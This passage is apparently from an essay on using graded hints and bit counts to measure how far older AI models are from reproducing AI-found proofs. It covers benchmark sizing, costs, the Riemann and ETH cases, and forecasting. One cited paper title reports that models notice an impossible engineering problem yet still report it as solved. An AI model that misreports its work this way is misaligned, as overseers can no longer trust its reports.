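The ranking can depend on the measure even without hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on a set of very hard exam questions, first by average success rate and then by how often they succeeded at least once in k attempts. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.62 for k = 5 and only 0.05 for k = 50. A tester therefore has to decide in advance whether to judge closeness to a proof by how often a model finds it or by whether the model finds it at least once in many attempts.

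Priced Guidance avoids some of these problems because the model chooses its own questions. The choice of guide model also matters little. Replacing one guide with another changed the median number of bits Opus 5 needed from 45.0 to 44.9 on a set of 40 papers, under a looser standard for a match. But some bits don't convey a useful idea. When none of the phrases a model offers is correct, it can use bits to learn the first two letters of the missing phrase. In the 74 successful runs of Opus 5 on the main test, these letter hints made up a fifth of the keyword choices and 45% of the bits used on them. If a model reaches "class field towers" by learning that the phrase starts with "cl", the number of bits is a poor measure of the mathematics it was missing, because the hint gave it only spelling.

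### How many theorems and attempts a benchmark needs

The amount of help a model needs to reproduce one theorem is weak evidence of how much it needs for another. *Agent-G²* (2026) reports how much guidance a small model needed on simulated household tasks, with 32 runs for each task and amount of guidance. The amount that led to success in 40–60% of runs differed from task to task. Even the best method that gave all tasks in a batch the same amount missed the 40–60% range 38% of the time.

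Results on single problems are also unstable. *Puzzling-Bench* includes 215 puzzles that two models attempted twice with identical prompts. Each model's overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, but between 9 and 13 puzzles flipped from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran Opus 5 twice. The median was 45.0 bits in one run and 46.4 in the other, but the values for individual papers were only moderately correlated between runs.

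A benchmark with too few problems can't rank similar models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) includes a 25-problem test on which seven models each solved between 22 and 25. A score of 23 has a 95% range from 75% to 98%, so the test can't rank these seven.

A rough calculation shows what assisted reproduction would need. Suppose that the difference between two models' thresholds varies from theorem to theorem with a standard deviation of s = 1.5 levels, which is an invented but plausible figure. Judging by the worked example, measurement adds an error of about e = 0.3 levels with 20 attempts per level, and about 0.6 with five. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of d levels at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

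(2.8 × √(s² + e²)/d)² theorems.

| Average difference to detect | Theorems, with 20 attempts per level | Theorems, with 5 attempts per level |
|---|---|---|
| One level | 19 | 21 |
| Half a level | 74 | 82 |

Cutting the attempts per theorem by three quarters hardly increases the number of theorems needed, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between theorems. Testers should therefore spend their money on more theorems instead of larger batches. About 20 theorems would be enough to compare models a full level apart, while closely matched models would need about 80. The standard deviation is the most important assumption, so it makes sense to estimate it first from a pilot with about ten theorems.

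The tester can save more by not running every level. If a model fails all five attempts at level 2, the tester can run the next batch at level 4, and three batches per theorem will usually be enough to find the threshold. For 82 theorems, that is 1,230 attempts per model, which at June's prices would cost about $15,000 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and $430,000 with ProofCouncil.

Some thresholds will still be missing. A model that succeeds in most of its unaided attempts has a threshold below 0, and one that fails even with the outline has a threshold above 5. The weakest models may be unable to use hints at all. In one family that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, the smaller models solved at most 12% of a set of school problems even when given the whole worked solution except the answer. Dropping such cases would bias the average, and replacing them with 0 or 5 would make the models look more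 alike than they are. A median avoids both problems as long as fewer than half of the thresholds are below 0 and fewer than half are above 5.

Finding 80 theorems shouldn't be difficult, since OpenAI's October release alone covers 372 problems, but writing hints for all 80 would be a lot of work. The theorems should come from different fields and not depend on one another, because 80 variations on the unit distance construction would measure little more than whether a model tries letting the degree grow.

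## What a short distance shows about discovery and about the future

When an older model reproduces a famous proof with little help, people draw three different conclusions. Some say the model already had the ability and nobody had asked it in the right way. Others say the real discovery lies in choosing what to believe and where to look, so the hint supplied the most important part. Brown's reply to Hoel suggests that ability comes in degrees, and that a stronger model needs fewer hints and fewer attempts. If the first view is right, models already in use could settle more open problems, and a new model's famous result is weak evidence of progress.

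### When encouragement is enough

Some models do stop too early. Jarred Sumner, who ran Anthropic's session on the Riemann zeta function and is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. According to Anthropic, Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents in a much deeper attempt, which led to a new lower bound. Sumner left the mathematical choices to the model, so it must already have had the ability when its first 650 ideas failed. But the second attempt also used a lot of computing, and the encouragement may have helped only by leading the model to use more.

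Anthropic's researchers met the same reluctance when they used Claude Mythos to look for mathematical flaws in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the AES cipher. Willison (2026) quotes their prompts in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, including a complaint that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". In other prompts, the researchers proposed a particular version of AES, refused to let the model change targets and insisted on an attack better than existing ones. Choosing the target is a hint, so this case doesn't show that encouragement alone was enough.

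The Mythos reproduction is the best evidence of an unused ability to solve the unit distance problem. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's staff had built the set-up after AI solved a different Erdős problem, number 1196. They therefore didn't need a method designed for unit distances. It is less clear whether GPT-5.5 Pro had the same unused ability, because Ma gave it a direction.

### When the choice is the discovery

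Three of the four conditions on Bloom's list concern what a mathematician is willing to believe and spend time on, and the last is a matter of technique, knowing enough class field theory. Litt, in Alon and colleagues, offers two explanations for why everyone can miss a short solution to a well-known problem. The people working on it may have settled on a wrong belief or a poor approach, or the solution may need ideas from an area they don't know, and in either case a hint removes the obstacle.

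This is a good argument against giving the test model full credit, but its strength depends on how many alternatives the hint ruled out. A direction hint rules out only one. Running the model twice, once with each answer, replaces the hint with double the compute, so the hint can't have contained most of the discovery.

An existence hint can be worth more than a direction hint to someone choosing among problems. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. If every problem cost the same to attempt, knowing in advance which ones the model could solve would have cut the cost by a factor of about 11, or 3.4 bits. But the source model didn't choose which problems to attempt either, since OpenAI gave it the problems and paid for the failures. An existence hint therefore saves the tester an expense that OpenAI covered for the source model, and reduces the test model's credit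 only slightly.

The hint to let the degree of the number fields grow is different because a model without it has many alternatives to try and no sign that it is approaching the answer, since Sawin's calculation shows that every fixed field gives the same bound. If a test model succeeds only after this hint, the discovery probably came from the hint.

### When ability has a price

A yes-or-no question about a model's ability can be misleading. The hypothetical model described earlier, which succeeds in one unaided attempt in 512, would have an even chance of finding at least one proof in 355 attempts. At ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's June price of $12 per problem, those attempts would cost about $4,300. A source model that succeeds half the time is 256 times as reliable, but a company willing to pay for the attempts could have made the discovery with either model. With the weaker model, the company would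 also need Lean or a patient expert to pick out the correct proof among hundreds of wrong ones.

The source model's success rate rose with computing time, which fits this view. The view fits less well if the older model never produces one necessary idea, because more attempts of the same kind would then not help.

### Results that would separate the explanations

The table gives the results one would expect from GPT-5.5 Pro on the unit distance problem under each explanation.

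| Experiment | It lacked only elicitation | The hint was the discovery | Ability is a matter of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided attempts with neutral encouragement and the source model's budget | It succeeds about as often as the source model | It almost always fails | It succeeds less often, but more often with a larger budget |
| The same attempts with the direction hint | Little change | A sharp rise | A rise, with the source model still ahead |
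| Reading failed attempts made without encouragement | It gives up early | It works hard on the wrong side of the question or with the wrong tools | It sometimes starts on the right idea and makes mistakes at various points |

Reading the failed attempts is the easiest of these experiments, and it is useful even if the model never succeeds. Shankar did this for the source model and found that most of its reasoning went into building a counterexample. If GPT-5.5 Pro spent most of its unaided attempts trying to prove the conjecture, the difference between the models would be in which approach they try. If it also looked for counterexamples but never got beyond fields of fixed degree, it would be missing a specific idea.

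A preference for counterexamples isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. Shankar's suggested explanation is some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and "a predisposition to attempt constructions". A model with only that predisposition would do well on false conjectures and waste effort on true ones. The tester should therefore run both models on recently settled conjectures, some true and some false, without telling the models which are which. A model with good intuition would shift its effort towards proof when the conjecture is true.

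For most results, I expect a difference of degree, with one or two steps where an older model almost always gets stuck.

### Why failure with an outline is stronger evidence

A model that can find a proof by itself should nearly always be able to complete it from an outline. The reverse doesn't hold, because completing a plan is easier than making one. Failure with a full outline is therefore better evidence that a model can't discover the proof than success is that it can.

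Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can find a certain proof unaided at a useful rate. The tester then gives the model an outline of the proof and tests whether it can complete it. In this invented example, the model has a 95% chance of passing if it can find the proof unaided, and a 60% chance if it can't. A pass should raise the tester's estimate from 50% to 61%, and a failure should lower it to 11%.

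Suppose instead that the model gets only the direction hint, which is weaker, and that it has a 70% chance of passing if it can find the proof unaided and a 10% chance if it can't. Passing now raises the probability that it has this ability to 88%, while failing lowers it only to 25%. The tester should therefore use the weakest hint with which a model succeeds to show that it has an ability, and the strongest hint with which it fails to show that it lacks one.

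The argument assumes that the model can use the outline, which Goedel-Prover might not be able to do, and that the outline doesn't lead it away from a proof of its own. What the model failed to do also matters, because if only the Lean version is missing, the model might still be able to discover the proof.

### Whether human experts were close

Wood's remark in the companion paper raises the same question about people. She believes experts like those who wrote that paper would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. In her view, then, mathematicians were a short distance from the result and lacked only a reason to work on it.

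Several facts support Wood. Victor Wang, another of the nine, notes that the complete argument takes a few pages and requires algebraic number theory at the level of a first or second graduate course. Most of the ingredients were in print. The experts improved the proof quickly once they had it. Wood's group would have needed to find any counterexample, not necessarily the model's, and Alpöge's one-page disproof of the strict conjecture shows that an easier target existed.

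The objection is that Wood made this estimate after seeing the solution, and reading a proof takes less time than finding one because the reader doesn't have to explore the dead ends. Tsimerman's attempt is the best evidence for this objection. Boris Alexeev had suggested that Tsimerman look for a counterexample using number fields of bounded degree, which gave him both the direction and the area of mathematics, but he made no progress. He calls the construction intimidating "even if you know what is going on". But he worked on the problem only briefly, and Wood imagines a whole group with more time, so his failure makes her claim less certain but doesn't refute it.

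Companies could test claims like Wood's with proofs they haven't yet published. In the two weeks between announcing its solutions in September and publishing the papers, OpenAI could have picked twenty of the problems at random and paid teams of specialists to work on them for a week. It could have given some teams only the problem, and also told others whether the answer was a proof or a counterexample. This would have measured human experts on the same scale as the models and replaced a judgement made in hindsight with a success rate.

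The same standard should apply to people and models. If Wood's experts count as capable because they would have succeeded if asked to find a counterexample, then GPT-5.5 Pro has at least as good a claim, since it did succeed after Ma told it that a disproof was known. If that hint disqualifies GPT-5.5 Pro, then being asked to find a counterexample disqualifies the experts too. I think completing the proof and choosing the right search both deserve credit, and that decades of human work on the problem show how hard the choice was. Alon says that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

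### Two models and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Comparing a model with another company's model can be useful, as can comparing it with an older one. In October 2026, models from two companies refuted the same famous hypothesis at almost the same time.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches meets a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. There are 2^n settings to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can do much better. More precisely, the Exponential Time Hypothesis states that for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each found a faster algorithm on 16 October. Leaving out minor factors,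 both take

2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps.

Since log log n/√log n shrinks to zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every fixed c. Anthropic says its model used 14 million output tokens and had no human input.

On this problem, neither company's model needed a hint, so the discovery didn't depend on a peculiarity of one model or one prompt. It isn't clear why both succeeded at about the same time. The models may have become strong enough together, having learned from much the same literature. Or earlier models could also have solved the problem, and both companies happened to try it in October. OpenAI's release of hundreds of results on 6 October may have persuaded researchers that famous problems were worth attempting.

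News of a competitor's success can also prompt a second discovery. In the Navier–Stokes case, Axios quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of the rumoured Anthropic result, "We were curious if ours could do it too." Such news is a less likely explanation for the two algorithms discussed here, because the models found them on the same day, although a rumour that a competitor was working on the problem could have spread earlier.

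Knowing when each company had tried the problem and failed would help decide between these explanations. If both companies had given the problem to every new model for a year, success on the same day would suggest that both had just reached the necessary ability. If neither had tried before October, an older model might already have been able to solve it. Running the companies' older models on the problem now would test this directly, as long as their training data ends before the announcement.

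In such a test, the direction hint could be unusually valuable. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume the hypothesis or a stronger one, and a model trained on them will probably expect it to be true. Experiments couldn't have corrected that belief. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The unit distance construction likewise beats a square grid only for huge numbers of points. In both cases, someone had to pursue an unpopular answer without numerical evidence for it.

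People then quickly simplified the result. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their refutations on 26 October. Two days later, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommended a simpler proof by Ryan O'Donnell, and Shiva Kintali had posted another. Both gave up the best running time to make the argument easier to follow. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) described an even simpler refutation.

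O'Donnell and Kintali had the benefit of hindsight, as Wood's experts did. They knew the answer and could read a complete proof, so the short distance doesn't show that people could have found the result years ago. Novaknown, citing *Science*, reports that OpenAI's first version of that proof was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

The simpler proofs affect how a tester should set up a reproduction. Any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n refutes the hypothesis, so the test model shouldn't have to match the companies' running time. OpenAI's Lean theorem has an extra factor of log log n in the exponent and still refutes it. Hints based on O'Donnell's proof would probably make a model look closer to the result than hints based on OpenAI's, because they leave it easier work.

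### Directing a model to a software flaw

The same questions arise when models look for security flaws. Anthropic reports that Claude found vulnerabilities in major cryptographic libraries where programmers had made mistakes in using the algorithms. Suppose a tester shows an older model the faulty function and the model finds the mistake. If the library has 2,000 functions and one flaw (invented figures), pointing to the right function supplies about 11 bits. But a program can replace this hint by showing the model every function in turn, which is far easier than listing every idea for a proof. The difficulty is then that a model that wrongly reports a flaw in 5% of sound functions would produce about 100 false reports along with the real one. A fair test therefore has to include sound functions, and the older model can find flaws in practice only if someone can check its reports with little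 effort.

### Forecasting unaided success

If an older model needs an outline, its successor needs the key idea and the next one needs only a direction, one would naturally expect a later model to succeed unaided. For example, if three models released six months apart have thresholds of 4.1, 3.2 and 2.2, a straight-line trend reaches zero about 14 months after the third model's release.

There is good reason to distrust this line, because the levels aren't evenly spaced and the last ones differ in kind from the others. Moving from level 4 to level 2 requires better mathematical ideas, but moving from level 2 to level 0 may require only better judgement of whether the conjecture is true, or a greater tendency to keep working. A new prompt could bring about either change in a day, while training a model mainly to write better proofs might never do so.

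The predicted date also depends on how many attempts people will make. If the model's success rate of one in 512 doubled every two months, it would reach one in two after 16 months. But after about eight months, twenty attempts would give an even chance of at least one proof. Forecasts should therefore state a number of attempts and a budget.

The closest evidence comes from van Adrichem and colleagues, who used smaller models' scores with hints to predict larger models' scores without hints. Their success is encouraging, but they predicted across model sizes rather than over time, and on questions with known answers. Campione and Brown found that the number of hints children needed predicted how much they later improved. But children keep what they learn from one test to the next, whereas a new model is the product of more training. Nobody has published hint thresholds for a set of research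 proofs, so whether they predict later discoveries is untested.

Testers could use existing models to check whether thresholds predict a newer model's unaided success. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all existed before OpenAI published its October proofs, which next year's models will probably have learned. A tester could measure the thresholds of GPT-5.5 and Sol on about 80 of the published results, use them to predict how often Astra would succeed unaided on each, and then run Astra. The thresholds would be useful if they predicted Astra's results better than the two older models' unaided success rates did.

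Gowers used the same kind of reasoning in May. He guessed that the unit distance proof needed few hints, and suggested that AI might have an advantage on such proofs but not be about to overtake mathematicians in general. He could see AI staying limited to such proofs for another two years only if it searched possible hints much less efficiently than people do, and he bet against a plateau. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October is consistent with that bet, but it doesn't show whether the limit remains, because nobody has measured how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof.

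### Comparison with the open-weight lag

The gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed models is often measured as the number of months since a closed model had the same score. First Proof allows a rough estimate for research mathematics. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five problems in June, and a system using the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none of the ten problems in October. That suggests a lag of more than four months, but the October problems were different and possibly harder, and Kimi K3 might have done better in another system.

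Hints could make this comparison more precise. In Wen and colleagues' test, the open-weight GLM 5.3 needed more bits of hints than the leading closed models to recover half of the papers' ideas. A tester could look for an older closed model that needed about as many bits as GLM 5.3 on the same papers. The age of that model would give the lag in months, even if no model could recover the ideas without hints.

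Gowers assumes that much smaller models will catch up with today's large ones within about a year. Hint thresholds are useful for forecasting only if they predict better than this simple constant lag. Suppose an open-weight model needs only a direction to prove one theorem but a full outline to prove another. A constant lag gives the same date for both, while the thresholds imply that the model's successors will prove the first theorem sooner. To check this, testers would need proofs that stay private until the next open-weight models are ready.
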